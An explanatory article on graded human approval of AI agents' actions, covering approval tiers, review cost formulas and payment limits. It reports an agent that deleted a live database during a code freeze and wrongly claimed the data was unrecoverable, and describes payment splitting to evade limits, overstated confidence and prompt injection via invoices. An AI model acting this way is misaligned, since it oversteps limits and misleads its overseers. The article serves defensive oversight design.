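# Graded human approval of consequential actions taken by AI agents

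## What human approval of an agent's actions is, and why it is graded

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of steps to pursue a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy software, pay invoices and update records. Some steps are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent's workspace in a way that costs money, affects people or is hard to undo. Human approval means that the system holds such an action until an approver, a person with the authority to decide, accepts or refuses it. Under graded approval, an organisation lets the agent take harmless actions freely and makes approval stricter as the possible harm grows.

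There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, instead describes features that most agents share. They plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user has defined. Software agents that follow fixed rules are not new, but the newer kind runs on a large language model and is harder to predict.

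### How an agent acts, and where a person can step in

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A call to a payment tool, for example, might give a supplier, an amount and an account number. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call this software the harness and count constraints and control points among its parts. An approval gate sits between the request and its execution. The harness holds the tool call, shows it to an approver and runs it only if the approver accepts.

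Human approval is useful because an agent can make the mistakes a clerk makes, such as misreading an amount or paying the same invoice twice, and can also fail in ways a clerk would not. IMDA mentions calls to tools that do not exist, and prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads, such as an email or the small print of an invoice.

Monitoring and later review are different from a gate, though people often call all three "human oversight". A monitor, human or automated, watches the agent while it works and can interrupt it. A reviewer reads the log afterwards. Suppose an agent tries to send three payments to a fraudster's account in one afternoon. With a gate, the approver can refuse each payment before any money leaves. A monitor might notice the pattern at the second payment and stop the third. A reviewer would find all three payments in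 the log the next day and call the bank.

IMDA counts payments, permanent deletion and messages to other people as irreversible actions, which suit a gate best. A gate delays every action it holds and takes up a person's time, even when the action is sound, whereas a monitor needs a person only when something looks odd. IMDA recommends using both a gate and a monitor.

An access control blocks a type of action entirely. An agent with no tool for changing a supplier's bank details cannot make such a change, so nobody has to review one. Organisations use approval gates for actions they want the agent to take in some cases but not others.

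### Four levels of involvement

IMDA describes four levels at which a person can take part in an agent's work, and credits the scale to work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and can pause the agent or take over at any time |
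| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as the deletion of a database or a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions afterwards |

In the January 2026 edition, the person at the top of this table "directs and approves" every step. IMDA's May 2026 revision changed that to reviewing and approving. The newer wording is better, since a person who directs every step is hardly supervising an agent.

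The scale describes how a person and an agent work together in general, but graded approval sets a level for each action rather than one for the whole agent. The same agent may read invoices unsupervised, pay small ones subject to a later audit, and wait for a person's signature before paying a large one.

### Older practice in banks and missile silos

Banks graded approvals long before they used AI agents. Under the maker–checker rule, one person creates a transaction and another confirms it. Citibank's *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a guide for business customers, describes a payments platform on which clients can require up to nine levels of approval for high-value or sensitive transactions. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citi, explains that the second person is there because everyone eventually makes a mistake, however clever or trusted they are.

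The other reason is to prevent theft. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* covers both mistakes and internal fraud, and requires a second person who is independent as well as competent. Separation of duties extends the idea from single transactions to whole jobs, so that the person who brings in the business does not also make the payments and reconcile the accounts. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2)*, a rule on banks' internal controls, lists approval limits, separation of duties and double signatures together.

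The military version is stricter. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the launch order with a sealed code kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. Both must then turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach. This two-person rule stops a single officer from launching by accident or out of malice. It doesn't protect against a terrible order that is genuine, because the officers check only that the order is authentic. People who approve an agent's actions can be in the same position if they see only that a request has the right form.

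The maker can now be an AI agent. A clerk needs minutes to prepare a payment, so a bank can keep a steady ratio of checkers to makers. An agent can prepare hundreds a day at little cost, while the checker works no faster than before. Software also doesn't face the dismissal and prosecution that a clerk risks by proposing a fraudulent payment.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, and the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and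 limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

For many systems, good monitoring and a working stop button might well satisfy the Act, which imposes no general duty to approve actions in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act lets EU or national law waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats it as disproportionate.

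Article 14 also does not apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and systems that meet them will be presumed to comply. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk even after these dates, so a company that puts gates around one does so mainly to protect itself.

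### Counting what approval catches and what it costs

The protection a gate gives depends first on its catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. The drawback is wrongful refusals, in which the reviewer turns down a sound request and somebody has to sort out the delay. Exposure is the most the organisation can lose through actions outside the gate, before the system asks a person.

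An invented payments agent will serve to put numbers on these, and every figure for it is an assumption. Each day it proposes 1,000 actions:

- 700 reads and drafts, which change nothing outside its workspace
- 250 payments under $1,000
- 45 payments of $1,000 to $50,000
- 5 actions that are larger payments or change a supplier's bank details

In every class, 0.5% of these actions are wrong. A review takes 8 minutes and costs $8, and a careful approver catches 60% of the wrong actions.

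| What the approver reviews | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Cost a day | Wrong actions among them | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 133 | $8,000 | 5 | 3 |
| All payments and bank-detail changes | 300 | 40 | $2,400 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Payments of $1,000 or more and bank-detail changes | 50 | 6.7 | $400 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Requiring approval for every action would take 17 people working eight-hour days, and 700 of their 1,000 reviews would be of reads and drafts. Two of the five wrong actions would still get through. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that approvers are as careful on the sixtieth request of the day as on the first, although attention tends to fall.

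Wrongful refusals make matters worse. If the approvers also refused 1% of the 995 sound actions each day, they would make about 10 wrongful refusals and 3 correct ones. Roughly three refusals in four would be mistakes, because even a low error rate produces many wrongful refusals when nearly all actions are sound.

The same arithmetic makes a poor approver hard to spot. IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But an approver who caught 60% of this agent's errors and never refused a sound action would reject 3 requests in 1,000, which is nearly the same record as that of someone who approved everything. To measure what share of errors an approver catches, the organisation has to know which requests deserved refusal.

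Money supplies the argument for grading. At $8 a review, with 0.5% of actions wrong and 60% of those caught, the cost of catching one wrong action is

$8 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6) ≈ $2,667.

In purely financial terms, then, a review is worth its cost only where a wrong action would lose more than about $2,667 on average. Payments under $1,000 fall below that threshold, and reviewing all 250 of them would cost $2,000 a day and prevent losses of at most $750. Reviewing the top 50 is more worthwhile. One approver can review them in under seven hours and would catch a wrong one about every seven working days. A wrong payment in that group could be worth $50,000 or more, and a false change of bank details can cost more than any single payment, because every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account.

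This calculation leaves out harm to people, which can't be weighed against the cost of a review. It also treats errors as random, but a fraudster would choose a payment size that nobody reviews.

Reported running costs suggest that human oversight is a large expense in practice too. In McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which uses model prices from early July 2026, oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, make up 20 to 25%. When agents are used to bring new customers onto a bank's books, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of runs. Even with that review, it estimates that opening an account costs about $10 to $30 in total, down from $50 to $150.

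These are a consultancy's own estimates, and the article includes little detail on the method behind them. The 70 to 75% is a share of variable costs only, which exclude infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey thinks human oversight may become less necessary for rule-bound tasks as agents grow more reliable. For now, it advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person, and worrying less about the price of the model.

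*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, uses the same figures to argue that applying approval too broadly cancels the efficiency automation was meant to bring. As a technology vendor, MongoDB has a commercial interest in that view, but IMDA, which has none, also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Pan adds that a checkpoint that rarely changes anything may still be worth keeping for audit or accountability, provided the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

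Releasing the hypothetical agent's 250 small payments without review also puts money at risk. The expected loss is modest, at 1.25 wrong payments a day worth less than $1,250 in total. But if the agent fails badly or an attacker gains control of it, all 250 payments could go to the wrong place, and the company would lose nearly $250,000 in a day before anyone saw a request. The loss could be even larger, because a $1,000 limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments.

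## Sorting actions into tiers by consequence

A limit on payment size would miss some of the most expensive mistakes the hypothetical payments agent could make, such as a false change of bank details. Organisations therefore consider several properties of an action before assigning it to a tier, a class of actions that share one approval rule.

### What decides a tier

The obvious starting point is to sort actions by the size of the loss a wrong one would cause if nobody noticed in time, including any later losses that follow from it.

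Reversibility can matter even more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, ranks it above every other criterion because an error that can be undone is only a setback. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day wastes a few minutes. IMDA contrasts such a booking with an email to an outside party, which is harder to undo, and adds that a change is hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

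Who bears the harm also matters. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects never agreed to that risk, and the company may never hear about the mistake. X0PA, a recruitment software firm in one of IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and hiring managers.

Effects that leave the organisation are harder to contain. A company can delete a file from its own server but not the copies that outsiders have saved. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts an office assistant's tool calls into four tiers by reversibility and by how far the damage could spread. Examples from the lowest tier to the highest are reading a calendar, drafting an email without sending it, sending that email to an outside recipient, and permanently deleting a file. The paper offers these tiers as research annotations, not as a security standard.

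Finally, an action can be unusual for the agent that proposes it. A $900 payment is routine for the invented agent, but less so if made at three in the morning to a supplier the agent added that day. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, combines fixed properties of an action with signals such as its frequency, its time of day and recent anomalies, so the same action can fall into different tiers on different days.

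Some papers use longer lists. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a whole agent on twelve dimensions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also includes as criteria whether an attacker can shape the action's inputs and whether there is an independent check of the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides actions into twelve classes, the last of which covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, since these actions extend what the agent can do.

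According to the same paper, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That comparison leaves out data leaks, so an agent that reads sensitive records may still need a higher tier.

### Four schemes compared

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers: autonomous, notify, and approve. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on building systems with agents, uses five. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers in a coding agent. IMDA lists triggers for approval instead of ranking actions.

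| Scheme | The agent acts without asking | The agent acts and tells somebody | The agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions | For a person: high-risk or irreversible actions |
| UT Austin | Reading; edits and tests in a local copy | Reversible changes to shared work, such as a draft code change | For a person: emails, grades, deployments. For two people or an emergency procedure: deleting data, replacing a master key |
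| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Reading and searching; edits inside the project folder | No such tier | For an automated reviewer: everything else |
| IMDA | Anything that meets no trigger | No such tier | For a person: high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user adds |

People read a notification only after the action has happened, so the middle column suits only actions that are still easy to undo by then. AWS's guide to tiered oversight allows medium-risk actions to run with a notification, but its security guide calls for one reviewer even on low-risk changes. A company that follows AWS's advice has to choose between them, and the stricter version could produce far more approval requests.

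UT Austin's scheme separates consequential actions from destructive ones, so the two can have different approvers. According to the lecture, the tier should depend on an action's impact, however simple the action is to carry out, because a single short command can delete a customer database.

Claude Code's first tier covers a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, plus whatever the user has chosen to allow. The second covers edits inside the project folder, which people can review later using version control software that records each change to a file. Every other action goes to an AI model, which approves or refuses it in place of a person. A person steps in only after the model refuses three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The tiers determine how closely software checks an action, and Anthropic warns that they do not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

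IMDA's triggers are so broad that a company applying them literally would review all 300 of the hypothetical agent's payments and bank-detail changes each day, because every payment counts as irreversible. The company could avoid this by using the framework's trigger for user-defined limits, which lets people require approval only above an amount they choose.

Any scheme also needs a rule for actions that nobody foresaw. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a permitted list, and sends the rest to a person. IMDA suggests refusing new kinds of action until the organisation has an approval policy for them. Either default is safer than letting an unlisted action through. Huang and Zhou also warn that a gate with too few classes holds up safe actions, while having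 too many makes the classification a burden to keep up to date.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, run without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a selection.
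- About 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, wait for an engineer to approve the agent's proposed fix.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

The strictest tier at Dayos is therefore an access control with no approval gate. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, so it is evidence that the scheme is workable but not that it is safe.

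### Choosing the approver

An action's tier can also determine who approves it. Many companies keep a schedule of delegated authority, a document that lists what each role may commit the company to. A department head might approve equipment purchases, while only the board can approve an acquisition.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for an agent. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. The more severe the action, the more confident the system must be that it falls inside the envelope.

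In AWS's security guide, an action's tier determines whether it needs one reviewer, several reviewers, or approval over a separate channel. The choice of reviewer should depend on who can check the request as well as on seniority. For the invented payments agent, a member of the accounts team could approve an ordinary payment by comparing it with the invoice. A change of bank details should go to somebody who knows the supplier and can telephone a number already on file. A finance director who only reads the request may catch less. Some actions justify two signatures, though the second takes extra work and doesn't always add much protection.

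### When a review pays for itself

The case for reviewing a particular action depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *d*, the catch rate
- *c*, the cost of the review, including delay and wrongful refusals

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review removes a share *d* of that loss and costs *c*, so the expected total becomes *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review is worthwhile when this total is lower than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to

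*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

For the invented agent, *p* is 0.5%, *d* is 60% and *c* is $8.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss a review prevents | Cost of review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | $500 | $1.50 | $8 | No |
| Larger payment | $20,000 | $60 | $8 | Yes |
| Change of bank details | $200,000 | $600 | $8 | Yes |

The $8 covers only the approver's time. If approvers refused 1% of sound actions, and each wrongful refusal cost $100 to sort out, the average review would cost about $9. The loss at which a review breaks even would rise from about $2,667 to $3,000, which would not change any of the three decisions.

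Of the properties that set a tier, irreversibility and harm to others raise *L* in this rule, an unusual request raises *p*, and a better-informed approver raises *d*. For example, a $500 payment is worth reviewing once its chance of being wrong exceeds about 2.7%, and a payment to a supplier who appeared that morning might well exceed that.

Research on when an agent should ask for help has produced similar rules. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that an agent should act alone only if its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from a wrong action. For a $20,000 payment and an $8 review, that threshold is 99.96%. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the threshold falls slightly, to 99.93%.

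*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its work to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the gain from handing over depends on the senior's added chance of success multiplied by the loss from an error. If both are equally likely to succeed, the handover costs money and gains nothing. Similarly, an approver who understands a task less well than the agent may add little.

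Both rules treat each decision separately, but errors can spread. A payments agent might copy a wrong account number from its own earlier records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm per action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In its example, this harm starts at a third of the cost of a review. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors didn't spread, but with the spreading the example assumes, the cheapest option is to review about a fifth of actions.

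The invented agent's $500 payments are close to that case. Each has an expected loss of $2.50, and reviewing it costs $8. If errors in payments do spread, the agent's owner might therefore review a sample of them. But as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out, reviewers become less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on their workload.

### Where the rule breaks down

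A company rarely knows *p*, because a new agent has no record and an attacker who controls the agent can make a chosen payment certain to be wrong. The rule still helps if the company uses it to calculate how small *p* would have to be for a review to cost more than it saves. For the $200,000 change of bank details, the answer is about 1 in 15,000. Few companies could claim with confidence that their agent is that reliable, so a company should review the change without waiting for a better estimate. For a $5,000 payment, the figure is about 1 in 375, and a company might not know whether its agent's error rate is above or below that.

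Expected loss is a poor guide to catastrophic losses, because a company can fail only once. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of costing a firm its entire $5 million. A review that catches 60% of errors would prevent $3 of expected loss and cost $8, so under the rule the action would proceed without review. Most owners would still pay the $8. They would also be right to doubt the one-in-a-million estimate, since an estimate of such a small probability could easily be off by a factor of ten.

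If *L* counts only the firm's own losses, the calculation can leave out harm to people outside the firm. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant, for example, costs the firm almost nothing. Adding an estimate of the applicant's loss is better, but some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value, and the people who suffer them gain nothing from cheaper reviews. Requiring approval for such actions regardless of the calculation is more defensible, as IMDA's trigger does for final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law.

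*Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that when an action must happen faster than a competent person can assess it, the organisation has to choose between automating it without individual approval and not automating it.

### Common errors in classification

The simplest error is to assign a tier to the tool instead of the action, because one tool can take actions that need different tiers. A coding agent can use the same upload command to save a program in the company's own repository, which is routine, or to publish it on an outside website, which may be a leak. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer treats only the repository the user is working in as trusted. A tool that edits supplier records can correct a telephone number or replace a bank account.

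The wording of a command can also be misleading. Anthropic's reviewer looks at what a command would do, so if the agent writes instructions into a file and then runs the file, the reviewer examines the instructions. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can require new approval for a command even if it resembles one the user has already allowed. In IMDA's example, the user has allowed a command that downloads a document, and a later version also writes a file to the computer. AWS's security guide advises against standing approvals for a type of operation because they remove human oversight from all future operations of that type.

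A system can also go wrong by trusting the agent's own risk label. The agent may be wrong, like those Anthropic mentions that mistake a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may also have influenced the label, since hostile text in an invoice can lead an agent both to propose a fraudulent payment and to call it low-risk.

Training may reward an agent for giving a false label. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses agents whose chance of approval depends on the confidence they report, and which earn no reward when an approver rejects them. If reporting higher confidence makes approval more likely, such an agent gains by overstating its confidence.

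AWS's security guide calls for fixed rules in ordinary code to determine an action's final tier, with a model's opinion as an optional addition. Anthropic uses a model for the hardest cases but shows it only the user's messages and the proposed actions, withholding the agent's explanations and the text its tools return. This removes the main route for hostile text to reach the model, though the model's decisions are still less predictable than those of a fixed rule. For payments, fixed rules seem the better choice because amounts and account numbers are easy to compare.

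Organisations often overrate reversibility as well. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a promise about recovery in a particular system, not as a permanent feature of a command. Deleting a file is reversible only if somebody has kept a working backup. Even then, restoring an old record can wipe out changes a colleague has made since. The paper sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and its default gate sends anything from R2 upwards to a person. The classes aren't meant to replace judging severity.

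Dayos lists password resets and access requests as fully reversible and says that errors among them do no lasting damage. This may be a mistake, because an administrator can revoke access within seconds but can't undo the disclosure of anything an intruder has already read.

Whether a payment is worth reviewing can depend on the estimated chance of recovering it. Suppose that trying to recall a wrong $20,000 payment costs $50 and succeeds nine times in ten. The expected loss from a wrong payment falls to $2,050, and a review no longer saves enough to cover its cost, because it prevents only about $6 in expected losses. If recalls actually succeed half the time, the expected loss is $10,050 and a review prevents about $30, so a company that guessed 90% without testing it would drop a review it needed.

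Agents can also misjudge whether an action is reversible. According to UT Austin's lecture, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent told its user that the data couldn't be recovered, but the restoration worked. A user who trusted that claim might have given up on the data.

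The hardest error to prevent is missing a harm that results from a series of harmless steps. Suppose one agent reads a list of suppliers, another puts it into a spreadsheet, and a third emails the spreadsheet to an address outside the company. The first two steps would pass almost any classifier, and the email might look like ordinary correspondence to a reviewer who didn't know what was attached. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that a group of agents can together carry out an action that none of them could perform alone.

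To catch harm that comes from a combination of steps, the system has to track where data came from and grade the combined result, not just classify each step more carefully. Claude Code does a little of this by treating a chain of linked commands as one action and by checking the task when one agent hands work to another. Without the handoff check, the receiving agent's reviewer would mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's. For harm that builds up through many small payments, a cap on the total is simpler.

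### Earning a lower tier

Tiers can change over time. One proposal is to start with strict approval and relax it for a class of actions once the agent has shown that it handles them reliably. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) takes this approach in a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can already read data and edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. Removing that approval would require evidence that the agents can submit jobs reliably without human correction.

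*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent reaches a level for one class of tasks when its test results meet a set standard, and drops back automatically if later results get worse, as they might after a model upgrade.

The evidence for relaxing approval has to come from checked outcomes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn to stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. That is reasonable for searches but would be a mistake for payments, because an approver who accepts everything would give even a careless agent a perfect record.

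The rule of three estimates how high the failure rate could still be after a run of clean actions. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean actions, a company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For actions worth $1 million each, a 0.3% failure rate means an expected loss of $3,000 per action. An $8 review that caught 60% of failures would prevent $1,800 of that loss.

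Together, the rule of three and the rule for when a review is worthwhile give the length of record needed to justify dropping a review. The last column assumes that all of the invented agent's daily actions in the relevant class are of that one kind.

| Loss if wrong | Failure rate below which review stops paying | Clean actions needed for 95% confidence | Time at the invented agent's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
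| $500 | 1 in 37.5 | About 113 | Half a day |
| $20,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 | 100 days |
| $200,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 45,000 | 9,000 days |
| $1 million | 1 in 75,000 | 225,000 | 45,000 days |

A good record can therefore justify releasing small payments almost at once and mid-sized ones after some months. But the invented agent would never qualify for the mid-sized ones, because its 0.5% error rate means about one mistake in every 200 actions. For the largest actions, no company could collect enough evidence in a working lifetime. It also can't rely on evidence from smaller payments, since large invoices may involve different suppliers, contracts and currencies.

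Even a long record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. A new model, type of invoice or tool can change the failure rate, so the count should restart when one is introduced. Requests that an approver correctly refused must count as failures, even though no money was lost. Fraud is harder to allow for, because an attacker can wait until the company stops reviewing a class of payments, and the earlier record would not show how the agent responds to that attack.

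## Limits on value, number and rate

When a company lets an agent make small payments without review, the most the company can lose depends on the limits it has set. A value limit caps the size of a single action, and anything larger has to wait for approval. A cumulative limit caps the total of all actions over a set period. Companies can also cap how much one recipient gets, how fast the agent acts, and how much several agents spend in total.

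### What each limit stops

| Limit | Example for the invented payments agent | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $1,000 without approval | One large wrong payment | Many small ones |
| Cumulative | $50,000 in any 24 hours | A flood of small wrong payments | A small theft repeated every day |
| Per recipient | $2,000 to one account in a month | The same invoice paid again and again | Theft spread over several accounts |
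| Rate | 40 payments an hour | A fault that runs faster than people can react | A slow fault |
| Shared | One $50,000 total for all the company's agents | Several agents each spending a full allowance | Any loss below the total |

Reaching a limit needn't end the agent's work. The system can hold the next payment at an approval gate until an approver decides whether the agent may go on.

A rate limit gives people time to notice a fault. The Business Times opinion piece *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* warns that an agent could make thousands of transactions overnight. Suppose a monitor needs half an hour to spot that the hypothetical agent is paying the wrong accounts. At 40 payments an hour, the agent would have made 20 payments by then, each under $1,000. With no rate limit, it could have made the whole day's payments in the first few minutes.

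A compulsory delay has a similar effect. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) describes an October 2024 Singapore circular on scams that requires major payment institutions to set a default limit of SGD 1,000 per transaction on personal e-wallets and to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when somebody logs in on a new device. A company could likewise hold an agent's first payment to any new account overnight.

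If a cumulative limit of $50,000 a day resets at midnight, an agent can spend $50,000 just before midnight and another $50,000 just after. The payments company Ripple avoids this by offering a limit over a sliding window, which always counts back from the present moment. But Ripple's customers have to set limits on each wallet separately, so a company with three wallets, each capped at $50,000, has a total exposure of $150,000.

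Limits can also apply to deleted records, sent messages and granted access rights, provided the system counts the right thing. One command can delete a million records and one email can reach thousands of people, so the limit should apply to records and recipients. Access rights stay in force after the agent grants them, so an agent that keeps within a daily limit of five could still grant 110 in 22 working days. The company should cap the number in force at any time or make each right expire. A count works well only for items of similar importance. Administrator access can allow more damage than a hundred rights to read a shared calendar, so it needs its own rule.

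### Setting the limit on a single payment

A review pays for itself when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the company would lose exactly the amount of a wrong payment, the loss *L* is the amount paid, and a review breaks even on a payment of *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*). For the invented agent this is again $2,667, which suggests a limit of about $2,700. This limit is sensitive to both the error rate and the catch rate.

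| Error rate | Catch rate | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | $13,333 |
| 0.5% | 60% | $2,667 |
| 1% | 60% | $1,333 |
| 0.5% | 30% | $5,333 |
| 0.5% | 90% | $1,778 |

A company with a careless approver should usually improve the review. It could instead take the formula as a reason to review less, because halving the catch rate doubles the break-even payment.

The invented agent's limit is $1,000, well below $2,667. By the formula, reviewing a $1,500 payment is a waste, because the review costs $8 and prevents an expected loss of only $4.50. The lower limit may still be the better choice, since the formula covers only one payment at a time.

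### Why the total matters

Limiting the size of each payment doesn't limit how many payments an agent can make. The invented agent's exposure of nearly $250,000 a day is based on its normal volume of 250 small payments. A faulty agent might make 2,500 and lose up to $2.5 million. A cumulative limit of $50,000 caps the exposure at that amount, however many payments the agent attempts.

| Limits in force | Most that can leave in a day before a person is asked |
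|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | No fixed maximum; nearly $250,000 at normal volume |
| Also $50,000 in any 24 hours | $50,000 |
| Also $2,000 per recipient and three new recipients a day | $50,000, of which at most $6,000 goes to new accounts |

The last row matters most for preventing theft, because changes to an existing supplier's bank details already need approval, so a thief would usually have to add a new account. An overpayment to a real supplier is easier to recover than a payment to a thief.

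The single-payment formula does not capture this danger because it does not account for how errors cluster. If each payment had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, ten or more of a day's 250 payments would be wrong on fewer than one day in a million. But an agent's errors often share a cause. If an invoice's layout changes, the agent might read every invoice number as the amount due. A hostile instruction saved in its notes could redirect every payment it makes.

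Suppose that every payment is wrong on one day in 200, and none is wrong on other days. The long-run error rate is still 0.5% and the average loss is the same, but the company loses a whole day's payments at once. A clean record is also weaker evidence when errors affect whole days. The invented agent makes 1,000 small payments in four days. Even if all are correct, the company has observed four cases, and it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 53% of days are bad.

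Errors with a shared cause are easier to find. If every payment on a given day is wrong, an approver who checks five of them, with a 60% chance of catching each, has about a 99% chance of refusing at least one. That estimate is too high when the error is hard to recognise, because an approver fooled by one forged invoice will probably accept the other four.

The right cumulative limit depends on how much the agent normally pays out in a day. Suppose the invented agent makes 250 small payments a day. If they average $150, they total $37,500, and the agent rarely reaches a $50,000 limit. If they average $500, they total $125,000, and the agent reaches the limit after 100 payments. Somebody would then have to review the other 150, at a cost of $1,200 a day, or would get used to approving them without checking. A higher limit would be better, or a rule that an approver checks a sample before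 releasing each further $50,000.

### Splitting

An agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting one large action into several small ones. A thief who controls the invented agent could divide a $3,000 payment into four of $750 so that nobody reviews it. The agent could also do this without intending to evade review. If the payment tool rejects $3,000 as too large, four payments of $750 may look like a reasonable way to finish the job. This is more likely if the error message gives only the maximum amount than if it explains how to request approval.

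*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested what customer-support agents do with a request that exceeds their authority. An operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, but the support role could refund at most $500 at a time. To pass, the agents had to refund nothing and refer the request upwards. Two multi-agent set-ups passed 57 and 54 of their 60 trials.

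Those good results depended on the model's judgement, because nothing in either set-up would have stopped it from submitting the full $1,200. An enforced limit of $500 per refund would block that refund but still allow partial ones, and three refunds of $500, $500 and $200 would pay out the full amount. The paper suggests requiring a further condition, such as a manager's authorisation, to prevent even a partial refund.

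The main defence against splitting payments is to add related ones together before comparing them with the limit. The system could total everything paid to one account, or against one invoice, over the past 30 days. Genuine instalments would also exceed the limit, so an approver might accept a whole payment schedule at once. This defence fails if a thief uses several accounts and several invoices.

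A company can also look for signs of splitting. If the invented agent makes far more payments between $900 and $1,000 than between $800 and $900, somebody should find out why. Random checks also help, because then no payment is certain to escape review. Reviewing 5% of the 250 small payments would cost about $100 a day. Assuming the usual catch rate of 60%, a thief who made ten such payments would face about a 26% chance that an approver refused at least one.

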